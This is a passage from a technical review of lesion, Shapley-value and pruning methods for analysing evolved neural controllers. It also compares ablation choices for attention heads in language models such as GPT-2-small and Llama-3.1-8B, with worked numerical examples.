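| Neuron 0 | Hardly any | Highest of all neurons |
| Neuron −4 | No clear effect | Negative |
| Connection from 0 to itself | Largest loss of any element | Highest of all connections |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Hardly any | Strongly negative |

Single lesions instead suggested that input neurons −1 and −9 were the most important neurons, and that neurons 4 and −5 were harmful, because the network scored higher without them. The results also seemed contradictory, since cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did none.

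Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the self-inhibition, neuron 0 became overactive and the player stood still and was shot. When they also cut the input from −4, performance recovered. Removing the whole neuron does no harm because it cuts both connections at once. In the evolved network, the self-inhibition offsets an input that a human designer would have left out.

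Fakhar and Hilgetag also looked at how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that disturbed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the disturbance had no relation to the Shapley values. Its relationship with the score isn't independent support for the single-lesion ranking, because both measurements came from the same lesions and missed the same things.

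They concluded that single lesions give biased results, which seems a little too strong. A single lesion correctly shows what the intact network loses when one element fails, and an engineer deciding which connection to protect needs to know this. The Shapley value averages over thousands of damaged networks, most of which play very badly and none of which evolution selected. The two methods measure different things, and it is a mistake to read either result as the element's importance in general.

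The article shows how easily this can happen. It interprets a Shapley value of −80 to mean that the element prevents the network, on average, from scoring another 23%. Yet the connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value, and cutting it in the intact network changed almost nothing, because it does harm only in networks that have already lost the brake.

The percentage may also be too low. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the values as adding up to the intact network's score of 337, but by the formula they add up to the difference between the scores of the intact and completely lesioned networks. A network with no connections still selects some action on every frame, so it could score points. If it scored about as much as random play, the values would add up to only 189, and an element worth 80 points would account for 42% of the total instead of 24%.

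Neuron 0's high rank among the neurons is also harder to explain than the high rank of its self-inhibition. Overexcitation by neuron −4 cannot be the reason, because lesioning neuron 0 never removes its self-inhibition while leaving the input from neuron −4 in place. Removing neuron 0 alone does no damage, so its value must come from games in which other neurons were missing too.

### Interactions between pairs

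To find elements whose effects depend on each other, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction for every pair of connections. They treated the pair as a single element and found its Shapley value, then subtracted the value each member has when the other is lesioned. In a network with only two elements this comes to

$$I = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

where v(∅) is the performance with both lesioned. A negative result means that the two overlap, and a positive one that they achieve more together than their separate effects would suggest. The redundant neurons A and B have an interaction of −1, and the self-inhibition and its input have +1. In the Space Invaders network, the strongest positive interaction was indeed between neuron 0's self-inhibition and its input from −4. The analysis also suggested other pairs in which a second lesion undoes the first, but their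 number is uncertain, because it depends on a cut-off that Fakhar and Hilgetag describe as arbitrary and on only 100 sampled orders per element.

Comparing a few two-neuron networks shows why the interactions are necessary. Each row gives the performance with different neurons removed:

| How the neurons work | None removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Shapley values of A and B | Interaction |
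|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Each does half | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ | +1 |
| They steer in opposite directions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | +2 |

The Shapley values are identical in the first three networks, although removing neuron A has no effect on performance in one, halves it in another and eliminates it in the third. In the last network, both values are zero even though removing either neuron ruins the agent's performance. A value of zero therefore doesn't show that a neuron is useless, even though the null player condition guarantees that every useless neuron gets zero.

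Interactions distinguish these four cases, but the same problem recurs with larger groups, because three neurons may interact in a way that no pair of them shows. Calculating interactions for larger groups takes a lot of computation, and the results are hard to interpret.

### One task and one measure

Contributions also depend on how the analyst defines performance. *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* (Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, 2006) illustrates this in the same foraging arena, but with a harder eating task. To eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for exactly K steps, close its mouth on the last one and then move on, so it had to count.

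In some of these agents, a neuron could accumulate voltage over several steps before firing. Each neuron had an evolved memory factor between 0 and 1, which determined how much of its voltage carried over to the next step. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues lesioned only this ability by setting the memory factor to zero. In an agent that counted to seven, neuron 1's ability to accumulate voltage mattered for overall success in the arena but had a value of zero for counting. The same ability in neuron 7 had a high value for both.

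Neuron 7's high value would have been hard to guess from its activity, because accumulating voltage changed whether it fired in only about 3% of the agent's steps. Two other neurons' firing depended much more on accumulated voltage, but they had low values because those changes in firing hardly affected what the agent did.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to modern networks, including a large language model and networks that generate images. It calculates a map of each unit's contributions to thousands of output pixels or tokens (pieces of words), instead of one value per unit. Additivity helps because the analyst can record the whole output after each lesion and calculate a value for every part of it without running further lesions. If a unit brightens one pixel by 1 and darkens another by 1, its value for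 the image's total brightness is zero, but the map shows both effects. The map is much more informative about what a unit affects, but it still describes the result of the unit's activity and not the process that leads to it.

### From a ranking to a mechanism

Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise say that their own values show where to look, not what an element computes. They found the brake on neuron 0 by plotting the activity of the neurons they had picked out using these values. They also recommend using single lesions to test specific hypotheses, as Beer did with his timed cut, rather than to map functions.

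Saggie-Wexler and colleagues worked in the same two stages on the agent that counts to seven. To isolate counting, they disturbed connections only while the agent stood on food, and measured performance as the number of food items eaten divided by the number of times the agent reached one. Of the 100 connections among the agent's ten neurons, those with significant values involved only neurons 1, 3, 4 and 7. This made the problem much smaller, but with 100 tests at the 1% level, about one connection could have appeared significant by chance.

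The team recorded the neurons step by step to find out how four of them count to seven, which the values did not show. Food excites neuron 4, which excites neuron 7. From the third step on, neuron 7 receives a constant input that is too weak to make it fire at once, but the neuron's voltage builds up until it fires on the sixth step. This firing inhibits neuron 4, so the mouth closes on the seventh step. Neuron 7 also excites the forward motor, and the agent moves on.

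The equation of neuron 7 then explains the timing. If its voltage starts at zero and it receives a constant input I, its voltage after k steps is

$$V_k = I\,\frac{1 - E^k}{1 - E}$$

where E is its memory factor, 0.43. The voltage is 1.61 times I after three steps and 1.69 times I after four. Neuron 7 fires when the voltage exceeds 0.05, so to fire on the fourth step of the build-up and not before, it needs an input between about 0.0295 and 0.0310. With an input 5% stronger it would fire a step too early, and the agent would close its mouth before the food was ready to eat.

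## How the way of silencing a neuron changes the result

The neurons that a silenced neuron feeds still include it in their weighted sums, so the analyst has to choose a value for its output. Most of the lesions described so far use zero. This choice can change which neurons look important, and running more lesions of the same kind will not reveal the effect. For example, *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* uses Shapley values to measure how regions in a model brain influence one another, and lesions a region by setting all its connections to zero. Its values were practically the same with 1,000 sampled orders as with 10,000, so the sampling was clearly sufficient, but another type of lesion might have given different values.

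### One neuron, five replacements

Suppose a neuron alternates between outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, spending half its time at each, and feeds a second neuron that has a bias of −5 through a weight of 10. The total reaching the second neuron's sigmoid is 10 × 0.1 − 5 = −4 or 10 × 0.9 − 5 = 4, so its steady output is 0.02 or 0.98. An analyst could replace the first neuron's output in at least five ways:

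| Replacement | Steady output of the second neuron |
|---|---|
| None (intact) | 0.02 or 0.98 |
| Zero | 0.007 |
| The neuron's average, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 at random | 0.02 or 0.98, wrong half the time |
| Activity recorded in another trial | 0.02 or 0.98, with the other trial's timing |
| The neuron's own output, partly corrupted | 0.02 or 0.98, wrong some of the time |

If the agent moves right while the second neuron is on and left while it is off, each way of silencing the first neuron produces a different deficit. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the agent drift left permanently. Setting it to its average makes the agent stand still, because the second neuron stays at 0.5, a value it only passes through in the intact network. Random values make the agent jitter, and a recording makes it scan back and forth at a normal pace but at the wrong moments. Depending on the lesion,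 an analyst might conclude that the first neuron is responsible for moving right, for moving at all, or for timing.

In a network with time constants, a random lesion can have nearly the same effect as using the average. If the simulation draws a new value every hundredth of the second neuron's time constant, that neuron averages them out, and its output stays between about 0.43 and 0.57 most of the time. To avoid this, the analyst can hold each random value for about as long as the intact neuron holds its own, or replay a recording.

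A recording keeps whatever the trials have in common. In the circle-catching task, every object falls from the same height at the same speed, so a neuron that always becomes active halfway down will do so in the recording too. Replaying the recording removes only the information in the neuron's activity that is specific to the current trial. That can be an advantage, as long as the analyst doesn't conclude from a small effect that the neuron is dispensable.

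The effect of setting a neuron's output to zero depends on its range. Zero is the bottom of the range for a sigmoid neuron, but the middle for a neuron whose output runs from −1 to 1. The result also depends on which connections the analyst cuts. Cutting the first neuron's outgoing connection affects the second neuron in the same way as setting the first neuron's output to zero. If the analyst cuts its incoming connections instead, the first neuron still outputs σ(θ), where θ is its bias. With a bias of 0 and no other input, it outputs 0.5. The second neuron's output is therefore 0.007 with one kind of cut and 0.5 with the other.

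### Lost information and abnormal activity

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a neuron's activity can harm a network. Deletion removes the information that the original activity carried about the current situation. "Spoofing" gives the rest of the network misleading information. The network may then respond as if it were in a different situation, or the replacement may conflict with the activity of intact parts and produce a combination that never occurs in normal operation. Replacing the activity with a recording can cause such a conflict even if every recorded value is normal, for example when the recording comes from a trial with a circle on the left but the sensors are responding to a circle on the right.

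The two-neuron example allows an exact separation if performance depends on how closely the second neuron's output follows its normal course. Let z be its normal output, z̄ the average of z, and g(a) its output when the analyst holds the first neuron at a constant a. The average squared error is

$$\overline{(g(a) - z)^2} = \mathrm{Var}(z) + (g(a) - \bar z)^2$$

The variance of z is the cost of losing the information, and no constant can avoid it. The second term depends on the chosen constant, and it is zero if g(a) equals z̄. If the analyst instead draws values at random from the first neuron's normal activity, the second term becomes another Var(z), since the second neuron then varies as much as before but independently of the situation. The table gives the errors when the first neuron spends half its time at 0.9 and when it spends only a fifth of its time there:

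| Replacement | Error, half the time at 0.9 | Error, a fifth of the time at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 0.232 | 0.149 |
| Average | 0.232 | 0.165 |
| Zero | 0.476 | 0.190 |
| Random | 0.465 | 0.297 |

All four replacements remove the same information. In the first column, about half the error from using zero or random values comes from the replacement values themselves rather than the lost information. In the second, zero does much less harm than random values because the neuron is usually near zero. The best constant there is 0.37, although the neuron's average is 0.26 and it never settles at 0.37.

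A neuron can also matter without carrying any information, as does neuron K, the always-active neuron from the earlier example of a misleading lesion. Setting K's output to zero makes the agent nearly insensitive to its sensor. Replacing it with its average, random draws from its past activity or a recording changes nothing, because each of these matches K's normal output. Analysts should therefore use zero to test whether the agent needs K, and one of the other methods to test whether K carries information.

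Two reviews of work on trained networks warn about setting outputs to zero, for a related reason. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes noisy results to disruptions that do not occur naturally in the network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends replacing an output with its average, which is less likely to produce activity that never occurs in normal operation. That advice suits a neuron whose output usually stays near its average, but not one that switches between two values, as many evolved neurons do.

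Animal experiments face a similar difficulty. In *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Williams reports on a study of rats and songbirds in which briefly manipulating a brain region could have very different effects from permanently destroying it. The results suggested that a sudden manipulation may disturb behaviour by affecting other parts of the brain. The advantage of a simulated agent is that the analyst can apply several types of lesion to the same neuron in the same trials.

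### Weakening the lesion

In 2003, Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin studied this problem in evolved agents. They used the contribution values that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues had defined, the numbers that best predict performance after new lesions. Both the values and the accuracy of the predictions depended strongly on how the analyst disrupted the lesioned neurons. In response, Keinan and colleagues introduced informational lesioning, which can damage a neuron's signal by any amount from almost nothing to a great deal.

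The method treats a lesion as a noisy channel, a term from information theory for a line on which some symbols arrive wrong. The neuron's proper output goes in at one end, and the rest of the network receives what comes out at the other. A simple channel of this kind replaces the output of a binary neuron with a coin toss on a share λ of all steps. If the neuron fires on half of its steps, half the tosses happen to be correct, so the network receives a wrong value on λ/2 of the steps. If successive outputs are independent, the information that still gets through on each step, in bits, is

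$$I = 1 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log_2\tfrac{\lambda}{2} + \left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)\log_2\!\left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

When every step is corrupted (λ = 1), the neuron transmits no information. At λ = 0.5 it transmits only 0.19 bits, so corrupting half the steps destroys about four fifths of the information. It transmits 0.71 bits at λ = 0.1 and 0.95 bits at λ = 0.01. The neuron's average firing rate is the same in all four cases.

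Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin found that weaker lesions allowed more accurate predictions. A simple calculation suggests why. One number per neuron could not describe the robot whose two neurons steered in opposite directions, because removing either made it circle and removing both let it drive straight again. Suppose a lesion now disables a neuron on a share q of steps, independently for each neuron, and that every step counts separately towards the score. With one neuron lesioned, the score is 1 − q. With both lesioned, the robot drives straight when neither or both fail, so its score is

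$$(1-q)^2 + q^2 = 1 - 2q + 2q^2$$

| Share of steps disabled, q | One neuron lesioned | Both lesioned | Prediction from adding the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.98 |

When two neurons are fully lesioned, adding the losses from silencing each one alone gives an absurd prediction of their combined loss. The prediction is nearly exact for weak lesions, in which each neuron fails on a given step with a small probability q, because the two rarely fail on the same step. As q falls, the interaction between them shrinks with q², while each neuron's own effect shrinks only in proportion to q.

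This also fits their finding that the contribution values approached fixed limits as the lesions became weaker. They interpreted these limits as each element's importance in the intact controller. That is a reasonable reading, but it gives redundant neurons almost no importance. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough. At q = 0.01, lesioning both lowers the agent's performance by only 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for lesioning a single neuron that has no backup. The redundant pair's share of the total therefore approaches zero as the lesions weaken. Very weak lesions fail to reveal redundancy for much the same reason as single lesions do, so an analyst looking for backups needs to use strong lesions.

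The third finding was that minute lesions could reveal an element's long-term effects on the network. Strong lesions may hide these effects because the agent fails before they can appear. For example, an agent that has to count to seven might have one neuron that must work on all seven steps and another that must work only on the last. Fully lesioning either one reduces the agent's success to zero, so they look equally important. If the lesion disables a neuron on only 1% of steps, the agent fails 6.8% of its counts when the first neuron is lesioned and 1% when the second is.

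Weak lesions need more trials because they usually reduce the score less. If scores vary between trials with a standard deviation of 0.2, a loss of 0.5 is three times its standard error after three independent trials with each version of the agent. For a loss of 0.01, each version needs 7,200 trials. Using the same starting positions for both versions usually reduces that number, but weak lesions remain practical mainly for agents that a computer can simulate quickly.

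### Removing one property of a neuron

A lesion can also be partial by removing only one of a neuron's functions. In the counting agents, for example, an analyst can remove just a neuron's memory, which is its ability to accumulate voltage. *Spikes that count* (Saggie, Keinan and Ruppin, 2004) compares the effects of this lesion with those of silencing whole neurons.

When Saggie and colleagues lesioned whole neurons in an agent that counted to five, neurons 1, 4, 9 and 10 all contributed significantly. When they removed only the neurons' memory, neurons 1 and 10 still had significant contribution values, but 4 and 9 did not. An analyst with only the first set of results might have assumed that all four helped to keep count by accumulating voltage.

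Saggie and colleagues also compared each neuron's firing with that of a hypothetical copy that had no memory and received the same input at every step. By this measure neuron 5 depended heavily on memory, but removing that memory hardly affected the agent, which recordings alone would not have shown.

### The best constant

Analysts of large trained networks have returned to the same choice. In their 2024 article, Li and Janson propose replacing a component's activity with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. If M(x, a) is the network's output for input x when the component is fixed at a, and M(x) is the intact output, the constant is

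$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

where L measures how far the two outputs differ and the average runs over the inputs for one task. Zero, the average and random samples all leave the component with no information about the current input, and none of them can have a lower average loss than a*. For constants this is true by definition. A random replacement has an average loss too, and at least one of the values it draws must do as well as that average, so the best constant does as well or better. Any extra loss from another method must therefore come from spoofing.

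Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. They gave it sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it had to predict the recipient's name. They then ablated the model's components one at a time. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on the same sentence with other names, so that most of the replacement stays consistent with the rest of the network.

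| Replacement | Loss compared with the best constant (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Random sample | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Average | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The best constant was bound to have the lowest loss of the constants, but the gaps did not have to be so large. For the median component, about 89% of the loss from zeroing was due to the zero itself. The rank correlations matter more for finding important components, and the correlation for zeroing is low enough to change which components rank highest. However, the reference method is also imperfect, because the altered sentence still resembles the original and the replacement may therefore contain useful information.

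A constant chosen for a task can also hide what a component does. If an analyst tested a foraging agent only inside the food zone, the best constant for its command neuron would probably be zero, since the neuron is normally silent there. The measured loss would be close to zero because the constant would replace the neuron's signal to the rest of the network that the agent is in the food zone. Using the neuron's average output has the same problem. Both can be avoided by choosing trials that cover all the situations in which the neuron's output should differ.

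For a small evolved agent, the analyst can easily find the constant by trying 101 values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one with the highest fitness. But Li and Janson's guarantee is weaker for such an agent, because its controller runs over time, so a random replacement is a whole sequence of values. Their argument shows only that some fixed sequence does at least as well, and that sequence need not be constant. If a walking agent's rhythm passes through one neuron, a recorded rhythm might keep its leg stepping while every constant stops it. Similarly, in Hannagan's tests of a network that looks around an image, replaying the attention signal from another image did far less harm than freezing the signal at its first value.

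### Comparisons in large networks

Most recent comparisons concern attention heads, components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over some reference inputs and the variation around that average. Zeroing removes both parts, while substituting the average removes only the variation. Neuron K illustrates this difference. In preliminary experiments, substituting feasible versions of the average often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper therefore uses zero, but treats a large effect as evidence only that the network needs the heads when they are removed completely.

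*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) searches for a small part of a model that can do a task alone. The search had to keep more components to maintain good performance when it silenced the others by setting them to zero. The paper's explanation is that all components read from and write to a shared stream of activity, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats its main experiments with averages as a check.

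Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of the model Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of mathematical word problems:

| Replacement | Word problems | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6% ± 6.8 | −60.2% ± 4.3 | −1.0% ± 0.8 |
| Average | −36.3% ± 5.9 | −55.4% ± 9.4 | −1.0% ± 0.5 |

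The differences between the rows are smaller than the variation between repeated tests, and removing five random heads lowered performance on the word problems by only about 6%. The heads the study singled out therefore clearly matter whether their output is replaced with zero or with the average. But the study used zero in its main work, so this check covers heads that had already stood out under zero and could not reveal any that stand out only under the average.

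Researchers can also choose whether a lesion is allowed to affect other components. Zeroing one attention head also changes the attention weights of heads in later layers. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) prevents this by running the model twice, first intact to record all the attention weights, then with the head zeroed and the recorded weights in place. The results were similar to those of ordinary zeroing, so the changes in later attention weights were not what made the lesions harmful in that model.

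A small difference in where an output is set to zero can matter more than whether it is replaced with zero or an average. In many models, a matrix mixes the outputs of all the attention heads in a layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head before this mixing with zeroing the corresponding channels after it. The second method is an easy coding mistake to make, and it removes part of every head's contribution. The equivalent mistake in an evolved controller would be to silence a motor neuron when trying to silence an interneuron that feeds it.

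On a task that required the model to copy text, the two methods' measured effects were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself, because two random lists of five from 144 heads would share nothing about 84% of the time. The correlation is much stronger evidence because it covers all the heads. When the zero was in the right place, the ranking was almost the same on new data (a rank correlation of 0.974), and the top five heads had a larger average effect on that data than matched sets of control heads.

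## Pruning a network to a smaller one

Unlike a lesion, pruning is permanent, and the analyst then explains the smaller network instead of the original. Researchers have made evolved controllers smaller by removing parts that seem idle, by deleting small weights while evolution continues to adjust the others, and by evolving a small controller from scratch. Removing only idle parts leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the smaller network is a piece of the original. The other two methods may produce a controller that has little in common with the original except its score.

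### Taking out the idle parts

Husbands and colleagues pruned their Sussex controllers by hand. The best early controller, for a robot with only touch sensors, had 14 units. They first removed the units with no output links, which is safe in a simulation. They then plotted the activity of the sensors, units and motors during a run, and removed the units that played no role in the behaviour.

The remaining circuit was small enough to follow link by link. While nothing touches the robot, unit 12, the generator unit, keeps it moving in a wide circle. When the back bumper or front right whisker touches the wall, unit 1 vetoes unit 10, which had been holding the left wheel at half speed. Unit 11 becomes active, and the left wheel goes into full reverse. Unit 9 also becomes active and vetoes unit 12, so the right wheel stops. The robot turns tightly away from the wall. Once contact ends, unit 12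 builds up again and the robot resumes circling.

This circuit covers two of the robot's six touch sensors. Husbands and colleagues left out similar circuits for the others to keep the diagram simple, so a robot running on the reduced circuit would not react if its front left whisker touched the wall. For the controller from about generation 70, they drew a reduced circuit that explains only the alternation between circling and moving straight. The full network could also turn away from walls, but the diagram omits the parts responsible. One controller can therefore have a different reduced circuit for each behaviour.

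An idle unit in these networks also produces a small output. Its own noise, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, passes through the ramp, which blocks the negative half and halves the rest, leaving an average output of 0.0125. This is usually harmless, but suppose an idle unit fed the later controller's unit 12, whose output hovers around the boundary between two motor speeds. Removing the idle unit would lower unit 12's average output by about 0.006. Unit 12's own noise spreads its output over a range of 0.1, so the share of cycles at full speed would fall by about six percentage points. Husbands and colleagues do not report driving the robot with either reduced circuit, a test that would have shown whether such small losses add up.

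A program can prune a network by testing it instead of reading plots. *Autapses enable temporal pattern recognition in spiking neural networks* describes evolved networks whose output neuron should fire only after the signals A, B and C arrive in that order. The program removes a random connection and tests the network. If performance drops, it puts the connection back and labels it vital. It continues until only vital connections are left.

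The order of the tests affects which connections survive. Suppose a network works if it has either connection c alone or connections a and b together. A program that removes c first must then keep both a and b, whereas one that removes a first can also remove b and keep only c. A connection that was vital when tested can also become unnecessary after a later removal. In the Space Invaders network, neuron 0's self-inhibition was vital only because of an input that the network did not need. A program that tested the self-inhibition first would label it vital, later remove the input, and keep the self-inhibition even though the network no longer needed it. To avoid this, the program has to test the vital connections again after each removal.

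In the spiking networks, the output neuron is rewarded for firing at any time between C and the next signal, so a pruned network could fire earlier, later or more often than the original within that interval and still get a passing score.

### Letting evolution delete small weights

Ganon, Keinan and Ruppin's *Evolutionary Network Minimization* (2003) prunes networks with a genetic algorithm. It starts from controllers that already perform the task well and adds one step to an ordinary genetic algorithm, the irreversible deletion of small weights. The surviving weights continue to mutate, and selection still depends only on the agent's task performance. In a later version, described in *Neurocontroller Analysis via Evolutionary Network Minimization* (2006), the deletion takes place during reproduction.

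Earlier methods added a penalty for size to the fitness formula, for example

$$\text{fitness} = \text{performance} - \lambda \times \text{number of connections}$$

The experimenter then has to choose λ. If it is too large, a poorly performing network with few connections scores higher than a good one with many. If it is too small, the network hardly shrinks. Ganon and colleagues use drift instead of the penalty. Mutations can move a weight that doesn't affect performance to any value, so eventually it comes close to zero and the algorithm deletes it. Agents in which an important weight has shrunk score worse and leave fewer offspring.

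Suppose a weight of 1.1 has no effect on fitness, mutation changes it each generation by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the algorithm deletes weights closer to zero than 0.1. Along one line of descent, the weight has a 50% chance of being deleted within about 250 generations and about a 75% chance within 1,000. Deleted weights never return, so the network can only get smaller.

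Ganon and colleagues report that the method removed a large part of their recurrent controllers while preserving the controllers' fitness and main functional characteristics. They also point out in the 2006 article that a pruned controller sets an upper bound on the size a task requires. If an agent succeeds with 20 connections, the task needs at most 20 and might need fewer.

### Small weights that matter

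Deleting by size assumes that small weights have small effects. *Dynamically Optimizing Network Structure Based on Synaptic Pruning in the Brain* warns that a useful connection may happen to have a weight below the threshold. In a CTRNN, a small weight can easily matter when a neuron is near the point where it switches. The self-exciting neuron with a self-connection of 20 and a bias of −10 switches on only if its input exceeds about 6.1. Suppose two other neurons, both fully on, connect to it with weights of 6 and 0.3. Deleting the second connection limits the input to 6, so the neuron never switches on.

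Large weights can also be useless. A connection of strength 15 from a neuron that is always silent does nothing. If the source neuron is always fully on, the connection carries no information, and an analyst can remove it without changing the network's behaviour by adding 15 to the receiving neuron's bias.

A better measure of importance combines the size of a weight with the sensitivity of performance to it. Among the alternatives listed in *Dynamically Optimizing Network Structure* are methods by LeCun and colleagues and by Hassibi and Stork, which use the curvature of the error. If training has already found the best value of a weight w, then for small w the error caused by setting it to zero is approximately

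$$\Delta E \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^2$$

where h measures how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from that value. A weight of 0.1 with h = 400 costs 2 units of error, while a weight of 2 with h = 0.5 costs only 1. Pruning by size would remove the wrong one.

In evolutionary network minimization, selection provides some protection, because a harmful deletion puts an agent at a disadvantage against relatives that still have the connection. But this protection covers only what the fitness trials measure, so a weight that matters for a rare situation, such as one unusual starting position, can be lost like any useless weight if that situation hardly ever comes up. In *Efficient Neural Network Pruning during Neuro-Evolution*, Siebel, Bötel and Sommer instead choose candidates for removal using data that the evolutionary search has already collected while setting the network's parameters,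 which takes little extra calculation.

### The same score from a different circuit

Evolution can prune so much because the surviving weights adapt, but this also makes the pruned network hard to use as an explanation of the original. A deletion that would ruin the original may do no harm if the other weights change to compensate. The fitness score does not reward a network for continuing to work as its ancestor did, so the pruned network may work differently.

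For example, let a sensor signal S of 0 or 1 reach a motor neuron with a bias of −4 by two routes, each with a weight of 4. One route is direct, and the other passes through an interneuron that copies the signal. Evolution could delete either route and double the weight of the other:

| Network | Motor output when S = 1 | The same, with the interneuron silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with both routes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
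| Only the direct route, weight 8 | 0.98 | No interneuron to silence |
| Only the interneuron route, weight 8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All three networks behave identically, and the two pruned ones are easier to read. But an analyst would wrongly conclude from one pruned network that the original doesn't need the interneuron, and from the other that everything in the original depends on it. Repeating the minimization several times would expose the problem by producing both circuits. Recording how far the surviving weights moved would also help, because a network whose weights have barely changed is a much better guide to the original than one whose weights have doubled.

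A small controller evolved from scratch has no such link to the original. Phattanasri and colleagues took this approach when they went from six neurons to three. In *Small is Beautiful*, Boshy and Ruppin designed a method for evolving small controllers. Instead of specifying each connection separately, the agent's genes contain a compressed description of all of them, and the degree of compression evolves along with the agent. The search therefore takes place in a smaller space and tends to find controllers of nearly minimal size. Such a controller can show that a task is possible with few connections, and how one small network does it. Finding out whether a larger controller for the same task works in the same way requires comparing the two.

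### Soft robots that lose connections

Nadizar, Medvet and colleagues (2021), in *Merging Pruning and Neuroevolution*, measured the effect of pruning on evolved controllers on a much larger scale. Each simulated robot is a biped or a worm made of ten soft squares that expand and contract. The controllers are feed-forward networks with the hyperbolic tangent as their response function. In one design, a single network with 360 to 2,880 parameters controls the whole body, and in others each square has its own network.

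Each trial lasted 60 seconds. After 20 seconds, the simulation set a share of the connections to zero, fixed for each run at between 12.5% and 75%. Fitness was the robot's average speed after pruning, and offspring inherited the weights from before pruning. The team compared pruning the connections with the smallest weights, pruning those that had carried the weakest signals so far (by average absolute value), and pruning at random. The main experiment took 1,170 evolutionary runs, ten for every combination of controller, pruning method and pruning rate.

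Random pruning made the robots much slower. With the other two methods, Nadizar and colleagues describe the final robots as comparable to robots evolved without pruning, though speed generally fell as the pruning rate rose. In support, they report that 66 of 108 comparisons with unpruned robots showed no significant difference. At most 36 of the 42 significant differences can involve random pruning, so at least 6 involve the other two methods. A second set of 72 comparisons covered bipeds and worms with a single central network, and 42 of these showed a significant difference between pruned and unpruned robots of the same shape. At most 24 of those can involve random pruning, so at least 18 of the 48 comparisons for the other two methods were significant. Each group had only ten runs, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two groups are equally fast.

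The team then pruned robots that had evolved without pruning. At almost every pruning rate, these robots did visibly worse than robots whose ancestors had been pruned. The good speeds in the main experiment are therefore largely due to evolution producing networks that tolerate pruning, so an analyst who prunes an ordinary evolved controller should not expect similar speeds.

Some of the robots began to move effectively only after the pruning. Fitness excluded the first 20 seconds, so there was no selection for full networks that worked. Analysing the pruned network in these robots would fully explain their later behaviour, but would not explain how the full network behaved. When fitness instead covered the period from 5 to 60 seconds, evolution produced robots that were nearly as fast after pruning as before, unless the pruning was random.

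Robots that moved equally fast before and after pruning did not always have the same gait. Nadizar and colleagues described each gait by the robot's footprints and the movements of its centre of mass. The gaits before and after pruning differed more when only the later period counted towards fitness. In robots evolved for the whole period, the difference seemed to grow at high pruning rates. Robots that lost no connections also changed their gait slightly between the two periods, so pruning does not account for all of the difference.

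In a preliminary test, the team fed regular waves into 90 random networks and pruned them by several measures of importance. In most cases, pruning connections by their average signal, without taking absolute values, changed the output more than pruning at random. A wave that swings equally far above and below zero averages zero, so this measure removes connections that carry plenty of information.

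Pruning by average absolute value avoids that mistake but can still remove the wrong connection. In the Sussex controller of generation 70, it would first remove the weakest of unit 12's three inputs, which averages about 0.1. Without that input, unit 12's average output falls from 0.675 to 0.625. If only unit 12's own noise is counted, the share of cycles in which the right wheel runs at full speed falls from 55% to 5%, and the robot moves mostly straight ahead.

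### Testing a pruned network against its parent

To explain its parent, a pruned network must at least match the parent's speed or score. An analyst can test the explanation further by comparing how the two networks respond to lesions, which trials they fail, and how they behave in conditions not used during evolution.

In a lesion test, the analyst silences the same surviving neuron or connection in both networks and compares how much performance each one loses. In the example with two routes, this test distinguishes the original from both of its pruned versions. It also reveals backups. If interneurons A and B are redundant and the analyst has pruned A, silencing B ruins the pruned network's performance but doesn't affect the original's. The analyst can also silence all the surviving parts in the original and leave only the discarded parts active. If the original still performs well, the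 discarded parts contain a second way of doing the task that is missing from the pruned network.

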